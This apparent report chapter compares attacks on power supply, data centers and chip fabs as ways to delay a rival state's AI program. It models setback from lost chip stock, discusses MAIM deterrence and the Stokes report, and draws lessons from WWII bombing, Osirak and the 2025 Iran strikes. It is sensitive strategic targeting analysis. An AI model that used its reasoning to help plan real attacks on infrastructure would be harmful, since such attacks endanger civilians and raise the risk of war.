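# Data centers, power supply or chip fabs: which loss would set back a rival's AI program longest

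## Why these targets are compared, and what an AI program is made of

Companies and states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a chain of industrial facilities: factories that make specialized chips, data centers that house them, and power and cooling systems that keep the chips running. Strategists have begun to ask what would happen if a state used force against that chain to delay a rival's AI program. Force could not erase what the rival's engineers already know, and the rival could rebuild, so an attack would only delay the program. It would also risk retaliation and wider war. The length of the delay would depend on the target, because a power supply, a data center full of chips and a chip factory take very different amounts of time to replace. The question is which of these losses would set a program back longest, and at what risk. This comparison assumes that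 the attacker can find and reach the facilities, which no real government could take for granted.

### From chip design to cooling

The chain starts with firms that design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. These chips are processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A finished design is a set of files that are easy to copy and store in several places, so design is probably the part of the chain that physical force affects least.

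A fab is a factory that turns chip designs into working chips on silicon wafers. Its machines lay down a thin film of material, print a pattern on it and etch part of it away, then repeat the cycle. The process takes many hundreds of steps, so a wafer typically spends months in the fab. Lithography tools print the patterns, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company sells EUV tools, which makes them a clear chokepoint, a stage of supply with few producers and no quick substitute.

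The wafers a fab produces need more work to become AI chips. Workers first cut each wafer into dies, the small rectangles that each hold one circuit. A processor die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers to it, so chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits right beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies into one working AI chip. A manufacturer needs processor dies, HBM and packaging capacity, so its monthly output cannot exceed the limit set by whichever of the three allows the fewest chips.

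Finished chips go into servers, and servers go into data centers. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, in one or more data centers, that an operator links to train a single model. "Compute" means the computing power available to an AI program, measured in operations or in equivalent chips. A country's compute stock is the AI chips already installed in its data centers, and its compute flow is the new AI chips that arrive in a given period. Fabs, packaging plants and memory makers together produce those new chips.

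The last parts of an AI program are electricity and cooling. A large training cluster can draw hundreds of megawatts, about as much as a city, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat that air or liquid has to carry away. Chips stop when they lose power and must slow down or stop soon after they lose cooling, but the operator doesn't necessarily lose the chips in either case.

A facility's place in the supply chain affects how soon its loss disrupts an AI program. A power failure stops work the same day. Losing a fab leaves every installed chip running, so it affects the program only when expected new chips fail to arrive. Which loss is worse for the rival therefore depends partly on the time period considered.

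An AI program also needs inputs outside these five links, including engineers, electricians, capital and raw materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes much of China's leverage to critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. Those inputs affect robots and other intelligent devices more directly than they affect the training of frontier models.

### Training, inference and why they share chips

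According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, the chips in data centers train, enhance and deploy advanced AI models.

A current AI model is a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training finds good values for these parameters. The cluster runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months.

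A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips finish in about 17 days and 5,000 chips in about 35. With a fixed design and a fixed amount of data, halving the number of chips doubles the training time. These are round numbers for illustration, well below those of the largest training runs.

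Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 200 billion operations per token in the same example. This is far less than the training run takes, but a widely used model produces an enormous number of tokens. Developers also use inference in research. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a developer that lost only its inference capacity would also lose some of its ability to train.

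Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both need fast access to the model's parameters in memory, so the same AI chips can do either. Some manufacturers also sell chips specialized for inference. The two differ more in how their chips must connect. A training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links, whereas an operator can spread inference over many separate sites, each with its own copy of the model.

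This overlap gives a damaged program a reserve. A government that lost its main training cluster could take over chips that had been serving ordinary customers and use them for training, if it could link enough of them together. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a July 2026 forum post built around a quantitative model of such attacks, says that nationalizing the surviving compute can significantly offset the delay. The size of the reserve probably differs between countries. Rhodium Group describes China as concentrating on spreading cheap, near-frontier models with openly available parameters, partly because American export controls limit its access to chips. For such a program, keeping many modest sites running may matter more than any single training cluster.

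### Where the question comes from

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that the major powers are already in a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

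The forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state racing for superintelligence may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and hold a capability that directly threatens other states' survival. Rivals have a motive to act in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so rivals also have the means. A state that understands both points should hesitate to race at all, and the threat of sabotage would deter it without anyone carrying it out.

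The possible actions form a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the rival has come.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes tampering by insiders. Fabs enter the scheme only here, as places where such tampering could happen.
3. Cyberattacks on the rival's AI project.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning attacks with physical weapons, on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
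5. Broader hostilities, in which a state climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between rivals or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". If they are right, comparing physical targets has little practical use, because a state could stop a dangerous project using the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks and insiders. The comparison matters if those fail, or if the attacker wants a delay of years, which interrupting a training run would not provide. The ladder is designed to halt one project at the last moment, so it leads to data centers as targets. A state that wanted to hold a rival back for a decade would have to consider fabs, and MAIM offers little guidance on that.

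Other versions of the argument emphasize different levels of escalation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which China is on the verge of superintelligence and the United States threatens cyberattacks on data centers. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would act in much the same way if the positions were reversed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the forecast to cover kinetic strikes on both the compute and the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

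The subject returned to the news in the summer of 2026. That March, Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. In late August, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration. It considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, might affect competition between the United States and China. Its nine recommendations to American policymakers include running a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. Neither the recommendations nor the executive summary mentions strikes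 on data centers.

The body of the report does mention strikes, according to passages quoted by journalists. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* both quote a written sentence from Stokes that places kinetic attacks last among the options and calls them "the most dangerous". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a milder passage about a "laggard state" that could attempt sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes then spoke at an online event in early September, where, according to Azernews, he urged agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to examine scenarios in which Washington might try to disrupt China's efforts.

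All three outlets drew on a single story in the *South China Morning Post*, and the claim became stronger as they repeated it. Wilkins reports Stokes as writing that the United States "could" try sabotage, while TechRadar reports him as saying that it "should". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presents an option for study as a proposal. Wilkins and TechRadar also say Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but in his introduction he declines to judge whether it will emerge and only assumes a world in which it is imminent or exists. The quoted wording supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. Stokes wants the government to work out in advance whether and how it would intervene, and he lists strikes as the last and riskiest of the options it would have to examine.

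The reaction in Beijing was hostile all the same. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares talk of such strikes to terrorism and warns of what follows once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a "strategic threat". That list nearly matches the targets compared here and suggests that Chinese commentators, at least, do not expect the idea to stop at data centers.

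### Time lost and escalation cost

Two measures make the targets comparable. The first is setback, which is how much later a program reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack. If a rival would have reached some level of AI in January 2030 and an attack delays that to October, the setback is nine months, regardless of the cost of repairs. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* roughly estimates that even extensive attacks on compute alone would cause a delay of about one to five years. That estimate comes from one model and depends on its assumptions.

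The value of a month's delay to the attacker is not fixed. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail to. AGI might also arrive gradually and without visible signs, so an attacker could strike years before there was anything to prevent, or after the rival had the capability it feared.

The second measure is escalation cost, the expected harm to the attacker and others from retaliation and wider war. Expected harm is the sum of the harms from each possible response, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a near certainty of limited reprisals. Stokes's options differ sharply on this measure, since he thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and sees the greatest escalation risk in missiles and bombs. There is no agreed rate for trading months of delay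 against a percentage point of war risk, so a target that ranks first on time lost may still be a poor choice for any government that takes escalation into account.

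## What counts as a setback

A setback is the difference between two dates, so it can't be read directly from the amount of destruction or the length of the repairs. Public debate often confuses the three, as it did after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that President Trump insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the program, while a classified Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at "maybe a few months". The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, expected Iran to need years to rebuild three sites.

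These officials disagreed about the facts, but they were also answering different questions. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, separates the time Iran would need to rebuild its program from the time it would need to make a weapon. It attributes much of the confusion to people who use the answer to one question to answer the other.

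### Damage, downtime, reconstitution time, setback and denial

Five terms keep the questions apart:

- Damage is the physical loss, such as a number of chips or a wrecked building.
- Downtime is the period in which a facility does no useful work. A power cut can cause weeks of downtime without any damage.
- Reconstitution time runs from the loss of a facility until its function returns, through repair, replacement or substitution.
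- Setback is the resulting delay in reaching a given capability.
- Denial means that the program never reaches that capability.

Suppose an attack destroys a tenth of the chips in a training cluster and cuts power to the rest, with 90 days left in the training run. Engineers restore power after three weeks, and replacement chips arrive after eight months. The damage is a tenth of the chips, the downtime is three weeks and the reconstitution time of the full cluster is eight months. The developer resumes the run on the surviving chips without waiting for the replacements, and the remaining work takes 100 days instead of 90. Including the downtime, the model is finished about a month late.

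A setback can also last longer than the time it takes to restore the lost capacity. If engineers spend a year repairing a fab instead of building the next one, the old fab's output returns after a year, but the planned expansion is still missing.

A setback also has to be measured against a stated milestone. Arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis estimate, according to CSIS, that Iran could still build a weapon within a year, using surviving centrifuges and uranium it had already enriched. Restoring the whole enrichment industry would take much longer. (Israel's Atomic Energy Commission disagreed and put the delay to a weapon at "many years".) The milestone matters for an AI program too, because training one advanced model takes much less compute than training it and running it for a whole economy or army.

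Denial is much harder to achieve by force than delay. Grajewski (2025) argues in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran* that bombing can destroy equipment but not knowledge, dispersed materials or a government's reasons for wanting the capability. Without a political decision in Tehran to stop, and without renewed inspections, she expects the strikes to delay the problem rather than prevent it. A single attack therefore seems to achieve denial only if the victim gives up. Syria, for example, did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

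Proposals for sabotaging AI programs differ in which of these is the goal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a standing policy of denial that applies to everyone, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects so that AI capabilities stay low and dangerous systems are never built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents sabotage as a way for states to block a rival's monopoly on advanced AI. A long enough delay could achieve that if other states used the time to catch up.

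### Delay and the gap between rivals

An absolute setback is a program's delay relative to its own earlier schedule. The gap between two programs is the difference between the dates on which they reach the same capability. An attack can cause a large absolute setback without changing the gap.

Suppose country A would reach some capability in January 2030 and country B in January 2031. B attacks A, A retaliates, and each loses a year. A now reaches it in January 2031 and B in January 2032. Each has been set back 12 months, but B is still 12 months behind A. The result is the same without retaliation if both countries buy their chips from one fab and B destroys it.

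Whether B has gained anything depends on why it attacked. If it feared that A would lose control of a powerful AI, the extra year may be worth a lot, because it gives researchers in both countries more time to work on safety. If B wanted to win the race, it has suffered the harms of a conflict and gained nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that although slowing the adversary is one of the central goals of a race, mutual deterrence also slows a state's own development.

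The gap between two rival programs changes only if one is set back longer than the other. If program A leads by 12 months and it alone loses nine, its lead shrinks to three months. If it alone loses more than 12, it falls behind.

The same reasoning applies to compute. *AI chips*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If each country lost half its chips, the ratio would stay the same, although both would be worse off.

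### Stock and flow

A program's compute stock accumulates from past deliveries, so when deliveries grow quickly, most of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock two years ago was one-ninth of today's, so eight-ninths of the current stock is less than two years old. Destroying 90% of it would wipe out roughly the last two years of deliveries.

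How long the loss lasts then depends on what continues to arrive. Let S be the stock just before the attack, and let it grow by a factor g each year. Without an attack, the program would have S × g^t after t years. Now an attack destroys a fraction f of the stock at time 0, and new chips continue to arrive on the old schedule. The program is missing f × S chips and stays exactly that many short, because later deliveries neither add to the shortfall nor make it up:

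stock after the attack = S × g^t − f × S

The lag, L, is how far the program is behind its old schedule. The undamaged program would have had this same stock L years earlier, when it stood at S × g^(t − L). Setting the two equal and dividing by S × g^t gives:

g^(−L) = 1 − f × g^(−t)

Taking logarithms to base g gives the lag after t years:

L(t) = −log_g(1 − f × g^(−t))

The term f × g^(−t) is the share of the planned stock that is missing after t years. It shrinks by a factor of g every year because the shortfall stays fixed while the planned stock grows.

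With g = 3 and f = 0.9, the program has 10% of its planned stock right after the attack, which puts it about 25 months behind. After one year it has 2.1S, or 70% of the planned 3S, and is 3.9 months behind. After two years it has 8.1S of the planned 9S and is 1.2 months behind.

Computing capacity is probably no longer tripling each year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, with signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of total capacity over one year at 2.6×. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3× a year since 2022 includes the surge of 2023.

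AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the stock would grow 2.25× a year. The July 2026 model of strikes on AI compute uses this projection as its baseline. The table gives the lag in months after a single loss of 90% of the stock, for each of the three growth rates.

| Growth of the stock | Right after the attack | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 25.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
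| 2.5× a year | 30.2 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 2.25× a year | 34.1 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

These rates are for the whole world. A country that has trouble buying or making chips may be growing more slowly, and would then take longer to recover from the same attack.

A lag of 25 months right after the attack means that the stock has fallen back to its level of 25 months earlier. Recovery takes less time than that because the program now receives far more chips than it did then. With g = 3, it regains its full pre-attack stock after about seven months. Based on chip count alone, a milestone that needs more compute than the program had on the day of the attack is delayed by at most about seven months.

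Even a program that lost every installed chip would regain its old stock after one doubling time, about nine months at the current rate. This assumes that deliveries stay on schedule and that the program has working data centers for the new chips.

### When deliveries stop

An attack on production, by contrast, causes no loss on the first day, and the setback grows while deliveries are stopped. If g is again 3 and all deliveries stop for two years with the existing stock intact, the stock stays at S when it would have reached 9S on the old schedule. The program is therefore 24 months behind when deliveries resume. After that, the setback depends on the level at which production restarts.

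In the more favorable case, production returns to its old schedule after the halt. The program receives 18S in the third year and ends it with 19S instead of 27S, so the lag drops to about 3.8 months. A year later it is 1.1 months. The halt has the same effect as a single loss of eight-ninths of the stock at the end of the second year. At the current growth rate of 2.5×, the lag one year after the restart is 5.4 months.

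If growth has to restart where it stopped, the program receives in its third year only what it should have received in its first. It then stays 24 months behind its old path for as long as growth continues at the same rate. This is the only case so far in which the setback doesn't fade.

Real production would probably restart somewhere in between, because compute grows through both more chips and better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading machines to yearly increases of 1.6× in the number of chips and 1.6× in performance per chip. Suppose a two-year halt stops the growth in numbers while designers keep improving the chips. When production resumes, the fabs make as many chips as before the halt, but each chip is two years better. With these growth rates, the lag falls from 24 months to about 15 after a year and eventually settles at 12. AI 2027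 attributes more of the growth to chip numbers (1.65×) than to better chips (1.35×), which would make the lag settle near 15 months. But part of the improvement in chips comes from better manufacturing, so a halt that also stopped the development of new manufacturing processes would bring the lag closer to 24 months.

An analyst therefore needs different facts for the two kinds of attack. For a single loss of installed chips, they need the share destroyed, the growth rate, and how soon the rival would otherwise have reached the milestone. For a halt in deliveries, they need to know how long it takes to restore the fabs and the level at which production restarts, which depends partly on whether work on new fabs and chip designs continued in the meantime.

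The lag also depends heavily on the share of deliveries that stops. If half the deliveries continue through the two years, the program ends that period with 5S instead of 9S, and the lag is 6.4 months, compared with 24 if all deliveries stop.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts chips and assumes that nobody changes their plans. Stored chips, better algorithms and reallocation would generally make the real setback shorter than the formula's estimate, while lost investment and repeated attacks would make it longer.

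An attack on data centers may miss chips held in storage. Grajewski describes a similar reserve in Iran, a stockpile of uninstalled centrifuge components that could support rapid rebuilding. If an AI program had stored chips equal to a tenth of its installed stock, it would have twice as many left after losing 90% of the installed ones, and its immediate lag would fall from 25 months to about 18. A year later, the stored chips would shorten the lag by only about half a month, because new deliveries would far outnumber them.

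The formula already counts chips on their way to data centers as deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. If the fabs stopped, the chips not yet running would delay the shortage by a quarter or two but would not shorten it, because the pipeline would have to refill once production resumed.

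Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that gains in algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for pushing beyond the current frontier. A full estimate therefore has to use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by these gains in efficiency. The gains depend partly on chips, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. A damaged program can run fewer experiments until its chip stock recovers, and it does not regain the lost research time afterward.

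The present sevenfold difference between the United States and China in their stock of chips amounts to about 26 months of growth at 2.5× a year. But when Epoch AI compared models' cyber capabilities in October 2026, the best model with openly available parameters, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. One model in one field doesn't establish the overall gap, but it is a reason not to assume that a lag in compute means an equal lag in capability.

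A government could offset even a very large loss of chips for its leading AI developer by reallocating the ones that survive. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Suppose a country's leading developer uses 15% of the national stock and an attack destroys 80% of the country's chips. If the government gives that developer three-quarters of what is left, it has as much compute as before. The attack would still do great economic harm, because everyone else in the country would have very little compute, but the leading project might lose only the time it takes to move its work.

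Lost investment would lengthen the setback by lowering the growth rate. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after that. Investors and insurers might well hesitate to back facilities that a foreign state has just shown it will attack. If growth fell from 3× to 2× a year, the program would slip a further 4.4 months behind its old schedule every year, which is more than the lag that remains one year after losing 90% of its chips. But a government might respond by spending more than private investors had planned, which would raise the growth rate.

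Repeated attacks matter most if the aim is denial, meaning keeping the program below a fixed level of compute. Suppose an attacker destroys 90% of the stock once a year while deliveries continue to triple. The lag settles into a cycle, falling from about 29 months after each attack to about four months just before the next. But the stock at any given point in the cycle still triples each year, so the program eventually passes any fixed level of compute. Preventing that would also require suppressing deliveries for as long as the rival kept trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a regime built on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and remains able to sabotage it.

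## Lessons from attacks on industry and nuclear programs

After some earlier attacks on factories and reactors, investigators measured the setback, or at least argued about it with evidence. The best documented case is the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War. Planners wrote down beforehand how long they expected each effect to take, and investigators examined German records afterward.

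### How the Enemy Objectives Unit chose targets

In September 1942 a handful of American civilians in London, most of them economists, formed the Enemy Objectives Unit (EOU) to advise the American air forces on what to bomb. Rostow, a member of the unit, recalls in *Waging Economic Warfare From London* that it looked for target systems (whole industries or services, such as all the plants that make oil) in which destroying the fewest targets would have the greatest, quickest and longest-lasting effect on the battlefield.

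The unit's analysts used "depth" for how far back in the chain of production a target lies. The deeper the target, the longer its loss takes to affect troops at the front. They used "cushion" for whatever absorbs the loss in the meantime, such as stocks, half-finished goods, idle machines and civilian output that a government can divert to the army. They also estimated how fast the enemy could repair the damage.

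Depth mattered because the Allies were working toward a date, the invasion of France. In April 1943 the EOU estimated how soon German forces would weaken if the production of ball bearings, which nearly all machines with rotating parts need, came to a stop. The unit treated each type of weapon as a pool that production fills and losses drain. Dividing the number in service by the monthly losses gives the turnover time, the period in which the pool would empty if nothing refilled it. Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, reproduces the estimates:

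| Weapon | Number in service | Monthly production | Monthly losses | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

At these loss rates, half the fighters would be gone about a month and a half after deliveries stopped, and half the tanks after five months. The EOU forecast that this would take five months for fighters and nine for tanks, counted from the end of bearing production, so it allowed roughly three and a half to four months for the cushion. It expected no decisive effect on submarines or trucks within any useful period.

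A report from the month before had drawn a general rule from the same kind of data. An attacker should target the production of weapons that the enemy uses up quickly, such as aircraft, but concentrate on destroying those already in service if they last, as submarines do.

### Ball bearings, 1943

Ball bearings looked like an excellent target by these criteria. About half of Germany's output came from plants in and around one town, Schweinfurt. The EOU also studied rubber, copper, aluminum, steel, textiles and several other industries, but Rostow reports that attacking bearing plants appeared to be the most efficient way to affect German war production as a whole.

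On August 17, 1943, American bombers struck Schweinfurt, which made between half and two-thirds of Germany's bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that the town's output in September was 35% of its pre-raid level. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, remembered a drop of 38%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). The figures are compatible if Speer meant national output, which a 65% loss in Schweinfurt would have lowered by about 33% to 43%. A second raid on October 14 was more accurate, and Speer thought it destroyed 67% of the town's capacity. By his account, stocks covered only six to eight weeks, and factories sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's bearings.

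The attacks on the town then stopped for four months. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 36 of 200 American bombers lost in the first raid and 62 of 228 in the second, and the Americans could not continue at that rate without long-range fighter escorts. The German government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials. He dispersed the industry while engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearings. The raids had also damaged machine tools much less than buildings. By the autumn of 1944, about a year after the second raid, output was back at its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

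The raids therefore caused a large and lasting loss of an essential component but no measurable setback in weapons production, because reserves and substitutes lasted until output of the component recovered.

Accounts differ on whether the planners chose the wrong target or the air force gave up too early. The economist Mancur Olson took the first view. According to the economics website VoxEU, he criticized targeting methods that assume fixed proportions, so that a factory with half the bearings makes half the tanks and the loss of any essential good cripples the economy. In a real economy, producers find substitutes and shift the shortage to whatever matters least. Speer took the second view and said that the Allies "threw away success when it was already in their hands". Air & Space Forces Magazine agrees with him. His opinion is a well-informed guess, because he never faced a sustained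 campaign against bearings. The attack on oil the following year is the closest thing to a test, because the bombers kept returning to those targets.

### Oil, 1944

Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel, including nearly all its aviation gasoline, in synthetic plants. The EOU had passed over oil as a target in 1943 because the industry had more plants than the available bombers could attack. By February 1944 it counted 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries that together made over 90% of the output of Germany and its allies. It judged that stocks would last only several months of military operations, but warned that destroying less than half of oil production over the next three months would not affect the fighting in the first month of the invasion. General Eisenhower at first gave priority to railways, because nobody could guarantee that attacks on oil would weaken German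 forces in the west by then.

The main synthetic oil plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, about 5% of the starting level. Rostow gives a proportionally smaller drop for oil from all sources, including refineries and imports, from 981,000 tons to 281,000.

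German repair crews worked as fast as they had at Schweinfurt. As many as 350,000 people repaired, rebuilt and dispersed the oil plants. Leuna, the largest synthetic plant, stopped after a raid on May 12 and was partly running again about ten days later. Bombers hit it again on May 28, and by early July it had recovered to 75% of capacity. Two more raids that month each stopped it for only two or three days. But the repeated attacks kept its output to an average of 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, about one and a half times what they dropped on the entire bearing industry.

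The fuel shortage reached the armed forces within months. Consumption exceeded production from May onward, and stocks were practically exhausted after six months. The Luftwaffe cut pilot training. In December 1944 Germany launched its last major offensive in the west without enough fuel, hoping to capture Allied supplies, and many armored units lost their tanks when the fuel ran out. Early in 1945 Soviet forces on the Vistula overran 1,200 tanks that had no gasoline.

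The Allied bombing campaign against German oil cut fuel output months before it cut aircraft production. German factories delivered 3,375 fighters in September 1944, their highest monthly total, although output of synthetic aviation gasoline had fallen from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000. The fuel shortage did not nearly halt production of aircraft other than jets until January 1945. Judged in the autumn by the number of new aircraft, the oil campaign would have looked like a failure.

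Attacks on oil worked and attacks on bearings did not, for several reasons. The bearing plants had four months to recover between attacks, while Leuna often had only a few weeks. Bearing production could move into small workshops, but a synthetic oil plant was a vast connected complex that was hard to break up. Losing oil also affected the front much sooner, because an army burns fuel directly, while a shortage of bearings must first slow tank production. And Germany was already using its best substitute for crude oil, the synthetic fuel that the Allies were now bombing. Olson's argument about substitution therefore fits bearings better than oil.

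The campaigns against bearings and oil are hard to compare because they were fought under different conditions. In the second half of 1944, the Allies controlled the air and dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey cautions, in its discussion of steel, that a target that gave poor results in 1943 might have yielded much more in 1944. A campaign against bearings on the scale of the one against oil might also have succeeded.

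The economic historians Harrison and Voth conclude that the German economy did crack, but only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than anyone had anticipated. Harrison adds that economic warfare and combat usually worked together rather than replacing each other. The loss of the oil plants, for example, hurt so quickly because German forces were burning fuel on several fronts.

### Osirak, 1981

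In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. An attack on a nuclear program is a closer parallel to an attack on an AI program than an attack on ball-bearing production is, because the attacker wants to delay a future capability and the two countries may not otherwise be at war.

Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor because it feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The case for the strike is that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors began to dismantle its nuclear program.

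This argument assumes that Iraq would otherwise have built a bomb sooner, and there are reasons to doubt that. Osirak was poorly equipped to produce plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had tried to do so illegally, it would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later, that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency.

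Whether the attack set Iraq's nuclear program back or sped it up depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack left Iraq on course for a bomb in 1993. If Iraq would otherwise have had a plutonium bomb in 1988, the attack set it back five years. If Iraq would otherwise not have started a serious weapons program until 1990, it might not have had a bomb until 2000, in which case the attack brought the date forward by seven years. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the attack, so historians who agree on what happened after 1981 can still disagree about whether it worked.

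Israel also had little chance of repeating the success, because a government that has lost an exposed reactor has good reason to spread out its next facilities, protect them and hide them better.

### Iran, 2025

The strikes of June 2025 hit a much more advanced program in Iran, which had built thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, by the Defense Intelligence Agency, to many years, by the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. In July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the strikes had set the program back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

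Grossi's estimate is compatible with a long reconstitution time because it concerns restarting a few centrifuges, not the whole enrichment industry. But the Israeli commission and the arms control experts Acton and Lewis, who gave Iran less than a year, both estimated the time to a weapon, and they cannot both be right. They disagree largely about how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges survived, and whether Iran could use them in secret.

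Those facts became harder to establish in the months after the strikes. The IAEA estimated that before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and that autumn the agency reported that it could no longer verify where the material was. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that a strike may halt a program for a while but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

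Events in 2026 do not show which estimate was right either. Iran was fighting again by March, and its drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The condition of its nuclear program in late 2026 therefore reflects more than the June 2025 strikes. Even the absence of a bomb would not settle the question, because Tehran may have decided not to build one.

### What carries over to AI programs

The lesson about repair applies most directly to AI infrastructure. If the victim can restore a facility in weeks, as at Leuna and probably in much of an electricity system, a single attack achieves little and the attacker has to keep returning. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already in a total war. A state that strikes a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime risks escalation each time, so it has to care much more about how long the effects of one attack would last. Those effects also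 depend on what survives. The machine tools at Schweinfurt outlasted their buildings, and an AI company whose chips survived the loss of a data center would likewise be in a much better position than pictures of the wreckage suggested.

Dispersal helped the German bearing and aircraft industries but largely failed for oil. Similarly, how well an AI program can disperse probably depends on whether its facilities still work in small units.

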